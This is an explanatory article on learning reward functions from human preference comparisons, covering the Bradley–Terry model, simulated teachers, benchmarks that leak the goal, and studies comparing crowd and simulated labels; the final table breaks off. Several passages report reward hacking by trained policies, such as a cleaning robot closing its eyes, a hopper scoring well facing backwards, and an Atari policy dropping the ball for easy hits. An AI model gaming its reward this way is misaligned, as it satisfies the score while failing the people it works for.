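# Learning reward functions by asking people in real tasks: practical obstacles

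## What does it mean to learn a reward function by asking people?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. A rule called the reward function assigns a number to each situation or action, and a training algorithm adjusts the system's behaviour to make the total over time as large as possible. The rule the system learns for choosing its actions is called its policy. The reward function is easy to write for a game such as Pong, because the game keeps score, but most of the work people would like machines to do has no score.

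One way around this is to ask people. They look at samples of the system's behaviour and pick the ones they prefer. Engineers fit a second model, called the reward model, to those answers, and the policy then trains on the reward model's scores. This method is called preference-based reinforcement learning or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), two terms that overlap in meaning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes its use in games, simulated and physical robots, image generators and the language models behind chatbots.

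### Why the rule is hard to write

*LLM-Personalize* (2024), a paper on simulated household robots, scores tidying a room with a reward of +1 for putting an object in a correct place, −1 for removing an object from a correct place, and 0 for everything else. This rule is short only because someone has already decided which places are correct for every object in the house. People disagree about this so widely that *TidyBot* (2023), which describes a robot that puts household objects away, rejects any single plan for all users.

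A designer could try to reward the result instead, but *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that a robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and one rewarded for cleaning up can make messes first. Smaller mistakes can also do harm. In an example from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is worth 1, 1.5 and 3 to the owner, and the designer simplifies all three to 1. The robot then ranks attic plus bedroom (2 points) above the kitchen alone (1 point), although the owner values the first at 2.5 and the second at 3. The simplification would have been harmless if the kitchen had been worth 2, but the designer can't tell which case applies without knowing the owner's original values.

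Real tasks have many more dimensions than the three-room example. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lists several for setting a table, including the layout of the cutlery, care with fragile plates, speed, and the comfort of people nearby, who don't want a knife pointed at them.

In practice, designers guess a reward function, train a policy on it, look at how the policy behaves and revise. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that all eight self-driving research teams that described their process for the paper had worked by trial and error. Language models now do much of this revising, and the rewards they write typically outperform human-written ones, according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026). A policy can still score well and behave oddly. On simulated walking and crawling tasks in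 that study, nine of 67 learned policies earned more than three quarters of the benchmark's reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. A scripted robot that hopped along facing backwards scored about as well. In a simulated care task, a policy with a good score for scratching an itch pressed the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. A more detailed description of the intended reward doesn't reliably help either. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill gave a language model an extremely detailed one, and the reward code it wrote was often no closer to the target than code written without any description.

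Good advice is even harder to measure, because no sensor can detect it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) reports that open-ended tasks have no ground truth to check an answer against, that human annotation is expensive, and that policies learn to exploit learned reward models. A program that checks final answers works well for mathematics but doesn't solve these problems. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares models trained on the same web questions. The one trained with an answer-checker scored 35.1 on a benchmark of open-ended requests, and the one trained with a learned reward model scored 47.8.

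### The learning loop

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made the following procedure standard. At first the policy acts more or less at random, and the system records what happens. Software then cuts short clips from the recordings, one to two seconds long in that study, and shows a person, the labeller, a pair of them, called a query. The labeller answers that the left clip is better, that the right clip is better, that they tie, or that it is impossible to tell. The contractors who labelled clips for the study had instructions to "select the one in which better things happen", with a line or two on what counted as better in each task.

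The recorded answer is a label. The software stores a tie as half a vote for each clip and discards "can't tell" answers. The reward model then trains on all labels collected so far, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy, using the reward model's output as the reward. As the policy improves, it behaves in new ways, and the software draws new queries from recordings of that behaviour.

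The three activities (acting, labelling and fitting) run side by side, so the policy never waits for a person. A reward model is useful because a policy may need thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to score by hand. Christiano and colleagues needed human answers on less than 1% of their policies' experience.

Asking people repeatedly during training also matters. When all the labels were collected at the start, the reward model captured only part of the task. In Pong, the resulting policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless identical volleys.

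When the system being trained is a language model, people compare two answers to the same request instead of two clips. The reward model is usually also a language model, modified to output a single number, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The loop may also run only once. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes offline training, which uses one fixed set of comparisons, from online training, which keeps collecting comparisons as the model changes.

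### From choices to numbers

A label records only which clip won. To get from there to a reward, nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. Let $R(A)$ be the sum of the reward model's numbers over all the steps in clip $A$. The predicted chance that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

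Suppose the reward model assigns clip $A$ a total reward of 3 and clip $B$ a total of 1. The difference is 2, so the predicted probability that a person chooses $A$ is $1/(1 + e^{-2})$, or about 0.88.

Training compares such predictions with the labels. Write $\mu = 1$ if the person chose $A$, $0$ if they chose $B$, and $\tfrac{1}{2}$ for a tie. The loss, which training makes as small as possible, is

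$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{labels}} \big[\, \mu \ln P(A \succ B) + (1 - \mu) \ln P(B \succ A) \,\big]$$

If the person in the example chose $A$, the pair adds $-\ln 0.88$, or about 0.13, to the loss. If they chose $B$, it adds about 2.13. The pull on the gap between the two totals equals the error in the prediction: 0.12 towards a wider gap in the first case, 0.88 towards a narrower one in the second. An expected answer barely moves the reward model and a surprising one moves it a lot. (This is logistic regression on differences in reward, for readers who know the term.)

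The formula uses only the difference between the two clips' totals. Totals of 103 and 101 give the same 0.88 as 3 and 1, so a reward model can rank two clips correctly without indicating whether either is good. Doubling the totals to 6 and 2 raises the prediction to 0.98, so the size of the difference reflects how consistent people's answers are. Because the formula adds up the rewards over each clip, a label doesn't show which moment decided the person's answer. The reward model has to learn that from many overlapping comparisons.

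Bradley–Terry also implies that people almost never make mistakes when one clip is far better. Christiano and colleagues doubted this and assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 0.88 to about 0.84 and caps every prediction at 0.95. The formula is popular more because it is convenient than because it describes how people choose. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls it a local approximation to a complex process, useful because the loss is simple.

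### Other ways to answer

Comparisons dominate because people find them easier to give consistently than scores. The drawback is that each one yields at most one bit of information, as Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, note. Several other forms of answer are in use:

- Ratings: the labeller puts a single clip into one of several grades, as in *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023).
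- Reward and punishment signals: a person watches the system live and sends positive or negative numbers as it acts, a stream that *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) converts into comparisons because people use the numbers inconsistently over time.
- Curves: the labeller watches a recording and draws a line with the mouse that rises and falls with how well things are going, a technique that the survey by Kaufmann and colleagues lists as reward sketching.
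- Corrections: a person repairs the behaviour afterwards or takes over the controls midway, as the expert does with a simulated car in the work of Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*.

### The simulated teacher

In much of the research on this loop, a program called a simulated teacher answers the queries instead of a person. This works because the task is a benchmark whose designers have already written a reward function. The teacher looks up this true reward, which is hidden from the learning system. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference learning, describes the simplest such teacher, which adds up the true reward over each clip and chooses the clip with the larger total.

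This teacher makes no errors. If two clips have true reward totals of 3 and 1, it always picks the first, whereas a labeller who followed Bradley–Terry would pick the second about one time in eight. It also always picks the first when the totals are 3 and 2.99. The "true" reward is only the one the benchmark's designers wrote, so if their walking reward gives high marks for hopping backwards, the teacher prefers hopping backwards.

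The first reason to use a program in place of people is that it answers queries immediately. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, contractors took three to five seconds per query, and a single training run used between half an hour and five hours of their time.

Simulated labels also cost almost nothing. The effect is visible in the same paper's graphs, where each curve for simulated labels averages three or five runs and each curve for human labels shows one. Zhu and colleagues write that most preference research in robotics uses simulated labels because of cost, and *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) already called this the standard approach.

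*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) cites scale and reproducibility as its reasons for generating labels automatically. Its largest dataset pairs each of 324 recordings with every other, for a total of 52,326 comparisons. At the contractors' pace, these would take 44 to 73 hours of uninterrupted labeling, and a second laboratory using different people would get different labels.

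The last reason is probably the most important. A true reward allows an exact score at the end. Lee and colleagues divide the true reward earned by the policy that learned from answers by the true reward earned by a policy trained on it directly, so a result of 1 means the two policies did equally well. This ratio can't be calculated for the tasks that motivate the method. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues observe in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* that true rewards generally exist only for benchmarks, so simulated answers can be used to evaluate a method but not to apply it.

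### Simulated world or simulated person

"Simulated" can describe the world in which the policy acts or the person who judges the policy. Each can be real or simulated independently of the other, so there are four combinations. In Zhou and Biyik's algorithm, for instance, the step that requests a label is the same whether a human or a program supplies it.

| | A program answers | A person answers |
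|---|---|---|
| Simulated world | Lee and colleagues: virtual robots walk and press buttons, and the true reward decides each comparison | Christiano and colleagues: contractors compare clips of virtual robots and Atari games |
| Real world | A program ranks recordings of a physical robot, for example successes above failures | Torne and colleagues: annotators compare videos of a robot arm that folds shorts and sets a table |

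Language models don't quite fit the table. A labeller reads the model's actual output rather than a simulation, but the request may be invented, and the labeller seldom has to live with the consequences of the advice.

Much of the evidence described as "real human feedback" belongs in the top right cell. In *LEMUR* (2026), two of the authors each answered 200 queries about a simulated running robot in under 30 minutes, and the paper notes that earlier studies had also relied on their own authors. For *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers answered 400 queries about a virtual robot arm opening a window. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used four participants from outside robotics for its virtual arm tasks.

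Such studies test something that a program standing in for people can't, because real people get tired, misread clips and disagree. But nothing breaks when the virtual arm drops a plate, the simulator supplies as many attempts as needed, and in most cases a true reward is available to score the outcome. The people also have limited freedom to judge for themselves. Contractors judging the simulated hopping robot were told to put movement to the right first and height second, which is close to telling them the benchmark's reward. The window-opening interface went further and displayed each clip's cumulative reward above it as a "soft reference".

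Even a simulated task may not have a true reward, however. Christiano and colleagues also taught the hopping robot to do backflips, using 900 queries that they answered themselves in under an hour. No benchmark had a reward for backflips, so they could only judge the result by watching it. Torne and colleagues also had to judge by watching when they trained a physical arm to move toast from a tray to a plate. They collected comparisons of 295 pairs of attempts, then ran each method's policy on the robot 20 times to see whether the training had worked.

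## What do simulated teachers and benchmark tasks leave out?

An experiment with a simulated teacher on a benchmark task replaces both the human labeller and the real task, and either replacement can make a method look better than it is. The simulated teacher's answers may be less noisy than any person's, and the benchmark task may push the policy towards good behaviour whatever the answers are.

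### A teacher with adjustable flaws

Lee and colleagues built B-Pref because a perfect teacher is unrealistic. Its simulated teacher has five flaws that a researcher can switch on and adjust. Two 50-step clips can illustrate each flaw. The simulated robot earns a true reward of 0.1 for every step it walks. In clip $A$, it walks for 30 steps and then falls, for a total of 3. In clip $B$, it lies on the floor for 40 steps, then gets up and walks for the last 10, for a total of 1. A perfect teacher always picks $A$ because its total is higher.

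Two of the flaws are parameters in an extended Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(R_\gamma(A) - R_\gamma(B))}}, \qquad R_\gamma = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the true reward at step $t$ and $H$ is the number of steps in the clip. The other three flaws apply before or after this choice.

- Random choice ($\beta$): at $\beta = 0$ the teacher tosses a coin, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches the perfect teacher. B-Pref uses $\beta = 1$, which gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, so the teacher picks $A$ 88% of the time.
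- Short-sightedness ($\gamma$): at $\gamma = 0.9$ the last step counts in full, the one before it 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and the first of the 50 steps only 0.006. Clip $A$ now scores 0.12 and clip $B$ 0.65. The teacher picks $B$ every time, because B-Pref leaves out random choice when it tests this flaw.
- Accidental flips ($\epsilon$): the program reverses 10% of the perfect teacher's answers, so the label favours $A$ 90% of the time.
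- Skipped queries: the teacher declines to answer if even the better clip falls below a threshold, which B-Pref sets at 10% of what the current policy earns on average over a stretch of that length. If the policy earns 100 per episode of 1,000 steps, it earns 5 per clip, the threshold is 0.5 and the teacher picks $A$. Once the policy earns 800 per episode, the threshold is 4 and the teacher skips the pair.
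- Ties: the teacher calls the clips equal if the gap between them is below the same threshold. The gap here is 2, so the teacher picks $A$ early in training and declares a tie later.

Random choice and accidental flips produce similar error rates on this pair but different ones on others. The random teacher is wrong almost half the time when the totals are 3 and 2.99, and almost never when they are 30 and 1. The flipping teacher is wrong 10% of the time in both cases. The random teacher also depends on the units of the reward. If the reward were 0.01 per step instead of 0.1, a teacher with the same $\beta$ would pick $A$ only 55% of the time, even though the clips and the labeller were unchanged.

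The flaws can act together. Early in training, a teacher with $\beta = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$ would choose $B$ about 60% of the time. Lee and colleagues switched on only one flaw at a time to isolate its effect, and they acknowledge that teachers with a single flaw may not behave like real people.

They then trained two algorithms with each teacher, on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks. Wrong labels, from random choice or accidental flips, often led to poor policies. Skips and ties did not, and on the four-legged robot they worked better than perfect answers, probably because the perfect teacher picks one clip even when there is hardly any difference between the two. Allowing for some random answers during training, as Christiano and colleagues had done, helped only slightly against the flips.

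In all five flaws, the program starts from the true reward, which captures exactly what the designers wanted, and reports it imperfectly. Except for short-sightedness, the flaws also produce errors with no consistent direction, so with enough labels the correct answers would outnumber the wrong ones.

### What people add

Some human errors have nothing to do with what the clips show. In their 2023 paper on real human feedback, Kaufmann and colleagues list several habits known from survey research: favouring whatever came first or last, settling for a quick answer, or choosing the same option every time. A labeller who always clicks left gives random labels if the software randomises which side each clip appears on, but teaches the reward model to prefer newer clips if the newer one is always on the left. Kaufmann and colleagues found no study that had measured how strong these habits are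 in reward learning.

Labellers' answers also change during a session, getting worse with fatigue and better with practice. The policy is usually at its most capable in the late queries, so tired people may have to judge the finest distinctions. Earlier clips can also affect later judgements, as when a mediocre clip looks good right after a terrible one. B-Pref's simulated teacher leaves out this effect because its answers don't depend on the clips it has already compared.

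A labeller who misunderstands the task can give consistent but wrong answers. Researchers try to prevent misunderstandings with written guidelines, in-person sessions, or a chat where labellers can ask questions. But even labellers who understand the task may be unable to see whether the robot has done it. Kaufmann and colleagues cite an OpenAI experiment in which labellers couldn't judge depth in a flat video, and the learned reward failed to capture the intended behaviour. A simulated teacher doesn't have this problem because it gets exact positions from the simulator.

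The time a person takes to answer a query also varies, from seconds to minutes. In the study by Christiano and colleagues, one labeller who departed from the usual schedule disrupted a training run. Distraction is a plausible cause of bad answers, especially online, where researchers can't observe the labeller, but the evidence from surveys is mixed.

People's answers also conflict. The same person may answer the same query differently on another day, and two people may want different things from each other and from whoever wrote the instructions. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 2019 language-model study by Ziegler and colleagues, in which hired labellers agreed with the researchers on 38% of judgements in a sentiment task and 46% in a summarisation task. (Labellers chose the best of four texts, so chance alone would give 25%.) The researchers agreed with one another only 60% of the time on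 a small subset. B-Pref doesn't include this kind of disagreement, because each of its tasks has one reward and therefore one right answer.

### Errors that depend on the clips

Which pairs a teacher mislabels can matter as much as how many. Simulated accidental flips are equally likely on every pair, but people probably make more mistakes when two clips look alike or when the decisive detail is hard to see. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) simulates errors that depend on the pair. One teacher errs on pairs of similar clips. Another errs on pairs that differ greatly in the force of the robot's movements, since violent movement looks unstable, and a third errs on pairs that are hardest for the reward model to rank. Hybrid teachers combine these tendencies.

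They tested the teachers on three simulated robots with RIME, a method that detects and corrects suspicious labels. With 10% of labels wrong, the final policy scored lower in 20 of 24 combinations of error type and robot than it did when the errors were spread evenly. On the four-legged robot, for example, the average score dropped from 575 to 326 when the errors fell on pairs that were both similar and hard to rank. Each average covers only five runs, and the runs varied widely, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single figure.

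Some of the exceptions make sense. With 40% of labels wrong, the two-legged walker scored 360 when the errors fell on similar clips and 120 when they were evenly spread. Confusing two nearly equal clips does little damage because the reward model learns little that is false. In the same paper, a small vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, labeled comparisons for a pole-balancing task and got 46% of them wrong, mostly on near-identical images. The policy still learned far more than it did with random errors at the same rate.

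This casts doubt on methods that researchers have tested only on random flips. On the running robot, at least one of three methods with no error correction did better than RIME in 94% of the conditions. It is still unknown whether real labellers err in these patterns, and the paper leaves user studies to future work.

Robotics papers still use B-Pref's simulated labelling errors. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) want to serve many users with a few policies, for applications such as exoskeletons and mobility aids. They simulate the users with 30 scripted labellers, each with different weights for three qualities, such as steady posture and regular gait. A labeller calls a clip good if its weighted score exceeds 0.5. To make the answers more human, the software draws one of B-Pref's five error types for each label. The errors have two strengths,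 which alter 16% or 28% of the labels. Kim and colleagues write that earlier papers often did the same "to strengthen the credibility of studies that rely on scripted labelers".

These scripted users disagree with one another, which is an improvement on B-Pref, but none of them gets tired, misreads the task or cares about a fourth quality. Kim and colleagues plan to extend the method to real people and physical robots.

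### Tasks that give away the goal

Benchmark tasks would still be a problem even if simulated teachers labelled exactly as humans do. A high score shows that the reward model learned something only if the policy couldn't have earned that score without a learned reward. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) argue in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that on many benchmarks, policies can score well without one.

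One example is Hopper, a simulated hopping robot. A policy trained with a constant reward of about 0.69 per step, whatever the robot does, earns about 1,000 points of true reward, roughly a third of an expert's score. The constant carries no information about hopping, but each attempt ends when the robot falls, so the policy collects more reward the longer the robot stays up. Training therefore teaches it to stay upright, which also earns substantial true reward on Hopper.

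The value 0.69 comes from imitation learning, where a model called a discriminator estimates the probability $D$ that a step came from an expert, and the policy receives a reward of $-\ln(1 - D)$. A discriminator that has learned nothing outputs 0.5 for every step, so the policy receives 0.69 each time. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, explain that an always-positive reward acts as a survival bonus, which makes it hard to attribute a good score to the learned reward.

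The same bonus does harm when the goal is to finish quickly. In a small example from their paper, the expert takes one step to a halfway point and a second step to the goal. A well-trained discriminator gives a reward of 0.69 for the first step, 1.10 for the second and nothing for going back. With rewards discounted by 1% per step, the expert's route has a total reward of 1.78. A policy that goes back to the start once before finishing gets 2.44, so training favors the slower route.

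Reward models trained on comparisons are also vulnerable, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two clips' total rewards. B-Pref always compares clips of equal length, so if the reward model adds 1 to every step, no prediction changes and no label can correct the error. But in tasks where attempts can end early, that extra 1 may determine whether the policy gets more reward by surviving or by falling over at once. Christiano and colleagues recognised this problem and removed early endings from their tasks.

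Removing the end-of-game signal doesn't always prevent a policy from scoring points without being rewarded for them. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained policies on 48 Atari games without the game score or any signal that a game had ended. They left out the end-of-game signal because a reward of +1 per step alive is enough for a high score in Breakout. The only reward was curiosity, measured by how badly a second model predicted what would happen next. In 75% of the games, the best version collected more points than random play.

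Curiosity encourages good play in Breakout because breaking bricks creates new patterns that are hard to predict, while losing returns the player to an opening screen that the model already predicts well. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers are good at leading players through a game by their curiosity. Random play is a weak comparison, though, and in a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious policy did worse than random play. Games differ in how well a policy can learn to play them without their reward, and the only way to find out is to test each one with the reward removed.

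### Recordings that give away the goal

In offline reinforcement learning, the policy learns from a fixed set of recordings without trying any actions during training. This suits preference learning on real machines, because people can compare old recordings at no risk. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested whether training on D4RL, a standard collection of such recordings, requires a reward at all. They replaced every reward with either zero or the dataset's average reward, then trained policies as usual.

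On recordings of a mediocre Hopper policy, replacing every reward with the average led to a score of 1,193, compared with 1,152 for the true reward. By the study's measure, 12 of 17 tasks lost less than a fifth of their performance without a meaningful reward. The other five did need one. In a medium-sized maze, for example, training with the true reward led to a score of 135, compared with 35 when every reward was set to zero.

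Imitation partly explains these scores. When all rewards are zero, the algorithm behind them copies the recordings, which works well if an expert made them. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that copying doesn't fully explain the scores. In about 16,000 training runs, they used zeros, random numbers and the true reward with its sign reversed as rewards. On some Hopper recordings, policies trained on these wrong rewards did much better than the policies that had produced the recordings.

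They trace this to two causes that work together. Offline algorithms are pessimistic, meaning they assign low value to actions that lead outside the recorded situations. And Hopper's recordings stop when the robot falls, so the longest ones tend to be the best. To stay within recorded situations for a long time, a policy has to keep the robot upright, even if its reward favours falling.

The effect has limits. All recordings of the HalfCheetah robot last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't show which behaviour is good, and training on wrong rewards mostly did no better than copying the recorded behaviour. Datasets with more varied behaviour also needed the true reward. The effect also relies on the pessimism of offline algorithms, and policies that explore during training remain sensitive to a wrong reward. Li and colleagues therefore confirm the objection for many datasets, but not for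 benchmarks in general.

They suggest measuring the problem by training on wrong rewards as a control. Their index divides the best achievable score by the gap between that score and the worst result from a wrong reward. If the best score is 100 and the worst wrong reward still gives a score of 90, the index is 10. If it gives 20, the index is 1.25 and the reward clearly matters. Kim and colleagues also use D4RL recordings, but theirs mix random, mediocre and expert behaviour, which should make their results depend more on the labels.

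Another safeguard is to teach opposite goals from the same recordings. Shin and colleagues took 1,000 random recordings of a pole swinging on a cart, each 200 steps long. On average, the pole swung clockwise in view for 71 steps and counter-clockwise for 72. Training on preferences for clockwise swinging raised the clockwise average to 128, and training on the opposite preferences raised the counter-clockwise average to 190. No bias in the recordings could explain both results. Shah and colleagues used Minecraft, a more open world, for tasks such as building a waterfall and taking a scenic picture of it, and had people judge the results.

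### What only simulation can do

Despite their criticism, Kaufmann and colleagues want simulated answers to remain a core part of evaluation, partly because they allow fair comparisons between methods. Lee and colleagues compared six ways of choosing queries for the four-legged robot by running each one ten times, with 2,000 queries per run, which takes 120,000 answers for a single type of teacher. If people had to supply those answers, the methods tested last would get more practised, or more tired, labellers than the methods tested first.

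Control over the errors is even harder to reproduce with human labellers. Researchers can't have a person mislabel exactly 10% of the clips and then repeat the session with the same clips at 20%. In a simulation, they know which labels are wrong and can check whether a method such as RIME finds them. This is harder to check with people because a mistake can look the same as an unusual preference.

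Researchers also used simulation to discover the leaks in the benchmarks, since a run with a deliberately wrong reward needs no labeller. User studies need only train one extra policy on a meaningless reward to add the same control. In Shin and colleagues' maze, training with zeros as the reward led to a score of 35, while training with answers from six volunteers led to a score of 123, so the people's answers clearly made the difference in this case.

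## How well do results with simulated teachers predict results with real people?

Many methods have been tested only with simulated teachers. *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024) surveyed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024. Fewer than half tested their method on people other than the authors, and only 41% of those included non-experts.

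Experiments with simulated teachers can predict how well a policy will perform when real people train it, or only which method will work best with them. Policies trained by people might all be worse than those trained by simulated teachers, yet the same method might still perform best. A company that wants to know how well its robot will work needs the first kind of prediction, but a researcher choosing between two methods can manage with the second.

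### A crowd and a program teach the same robot

*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) reports an unusually large comparison run at Apple. The team taught a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run, using answers from either a crowd or a perfect simulated teacher.

The robot first moved about for 10,000 steps without any task. Ten rounds of queries followed, one every 20,000 steps, with the last at step 190,000. For each round, the software picked 200 pairs of clips that were hard for the reward model to rank. Fifty people voted on each pair, and the majority vote became the label. If most voters chose "cannot tell", the software dropped the pair, which happened to at most 27 pairs in a round. The reward model trained on 100 labels per round, or 1,000 per task. After the last round, the policy kept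 training until step 500,000. In total, 2,033 people in 46 countries gave about 280,000 answers, an average of 138 each.

Each score below is a policy's true reward as a fraction of the true reward earned by a policy trained directly on it, averaged over a stretch of training.

| Task | After one round of queries | Up to step 190,000 | After step 190,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | People 0.66, program 0.54 | People 0.59, program 0.60 | People 0.61, program 0.96 |
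| Walk | People 0.87, program 0.69 | People 0.56, program 0.54 | People 0.80, program 0.91 |
| Run | People 1.01, program 0.96 | People 0.40, program 0.42 | People 0.53, program 0.60 |

The first column comes from a separate test, in which each policy trained for 20,000 steps on a reward model that had seen only the first round of labels. People did better on all three tasks. (The 1.01 for running doesn't mean that the robot could run, because the ratio compares it with a policy that had trained just as briefly.)

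Metcalf and colleagues attribute the crowd's early lead to ties. In the first round the robot is mostly flailing, and the crowd called some pairs a tie, so the reward model wasn't trained on meaningless distinctions between them. The simulated teacher never declared a tie, though ties had helped when Lee and colleagues had a program declare them.

Agreement between the crowd's labels and the program's was a poor guide to how similar the policies were. In the first round, the crowd's majority agreed with the program on 75% of pairs for walking, 71% for standing and 58% for running, but running had the smallest difference in score.

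### Why the crowd fell behind

Averaged over the ten rounds of queries, the simulated teacher and the crowd did equally well. After the last round, the simulated teacher's standing policy rose to 0.96, while the crowd's stayed near 0.6. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people guide a policy less well as its behaviour approaches the target, because the clips become harder to judge.

Their data on agreement fit this explanation poorly, because people who can't tell two clips apart should split or declare ties more often. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement (0 means no more than chance, 1 means unanimous), rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, as people's advantage over the program disappeared. On standing, where the final gap was widest, the votes moved steadily from ties to clear preferences.

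Keeping only the labels that people agreed on did not help either. In a test on the first round, reward models trained on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement led to scores of 0.55 for standing and 0.56 for walking, compared with 0.66 and 0.87 for 100 pairs picked at random. The high-agreement pairs led to a higher score only on running (1.08 compared with 1.01). The pairs with the lowest agreement gave the worst policy on every task.

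Another possibility is that the crowd taught a slightly different task. Metcalf and colleagues scored every policy with the benchmark's reward, which also determined the program's answers. The people had never seen that reward, so their answers could conflict with it.

The robot ran under the crowd's walking policy, with both feet leaving the ground. The instructions may be the reason. Metcalf and colleagues reused the text that Christiano and colleagues had written for an earlier walking robot, which ranks movement to the right first and the height of the robot's centre second. It includes no instruction to prefer walking, so labellers who follow it will tend to choose the faster clip. The robot may even have walked under the crowd's running policy, since the pictures don't make clear whether both feet ever left the ground.

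It remains unclear how much this lowered the scores. Metcalf and colleagues report no test in which a new group of people compared the final policies side by side. Such a group might have preferred the policies trained on the crowd's labels. For standing, it is also harder to defend the explanation that the crowd had a different idea of the task. In the last rounds, the crowd's labels matched the program's slightly more often than before for standing and running, and less often only for walking.

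The timing of the labels may matter more than the labels themselves. The gap opened when the queries stopped, with 310,000 steps of training left. Until then, each round of labels could correct the reward model's mistakes about the policy's newest behaviour. After that, the reward model was fixed, and the one fitted to the crowd's answers seems to have worked less well on behaviour that nobody had labelled. Continuing the queries until the end of training would show whether people can close the gap.

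All these figures also overstate how well ordinary human labelling works, because few projects can afford 50 votes per pair. If each voter is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of 51 people is right about 93% of the time. If each is right 70% of the time, the majority is almost never wrong. Voting removes individual mistakes but not misunderstandings that most voters share. A project that collects one answer per query would face both kinds of error, and could expect a larger gap than the one in the table. The ten training runs per task all used the same pool of human labels, so the spread between them doesn't measure how much the result would change with a different crowd.

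### Comparisons on older robots and games

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues compared answers from people with simulated answers from a program. On eight simulated robot tasks, they compared 700 human answers with 350, 700 and 1,400 simulated ones. Depending on the task, a human answer was between half as useful as a simulated one and equally useful. On most of the Atari games they tested, 5,500 human answers did as well as 5,500 simulated ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 simulated ones.

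People did better than simulated teachers in two tasks, Ant and Enduro. Labellers for Ant, a four-legged robot, were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright, which helped it learn to move. The benchmark's reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus helped less. In Enduro, a racing game, a policy that acts at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely earns points it can learn from. The labellers rewarded any progress towards overtaking, which gave the policy something to learn from. In Q*bert, however, the policy trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

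Christiano and colleagues also removed the robot tasks' standard penalties for strong motor forces, which people can't see in a video, so that human and simulated teachers could agree. That adjustment isn't possible in a real task if the owner cares about something invisible, such as wear on a motor. The comparison is also statistically weak because each task had only one human run. For two of the robots, an author gave the answers.

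Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found that the kind of help people gave in Enduro can also make results worse. Their policies for nine Atari games first imitated an expert's play and then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons. Human answers worked better than simulated ones only in Beamrider. They worked about as well in most games and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

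The labellers apparently tried to steer the policy. In Pong and Breakout, they prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points. The reward model learned this so well that the policy sometimes benefited from dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game, they marked down deaths, which the game's score doesn't penalise, and the policy became passive. They also favoured clips in which the character seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, but this trapped policies in repetitive movements instead of encouraging exploration.

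Simple labelling mistakes explain less of the gap. The labellers got 5 to 10% of the pairs wrong. When Ibarz and colleagues gave the simulated teacher similar error rates, performance hardly dropped in most games, though it did in Montezuma's Revenge. Testing with random errors would therefore have predicted trouble in that game, but it wouldn't have revealed the reward for dropping the ball. As in the 2017 study, each human condition was run only once.

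The more recent *Uni-RLHF* (2024), a platform and benchmark for human feedback, used about 100 paid workers with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning. In five Atari games, with 2,000 comparisons per game, policies trained on the workers' answers scored at least as high as policies trained on simulated answers. Four of the games also appear in both older studies.

| Game | Christiano and colleagues | Ibarz and colleagues | *Uni-RLHF* |
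|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | People similar or slightly worse | People clearly worse | People better (33.5 against 3.0) |
| Enduro | People better | Similar | Similar (191.5 against 189.5) |
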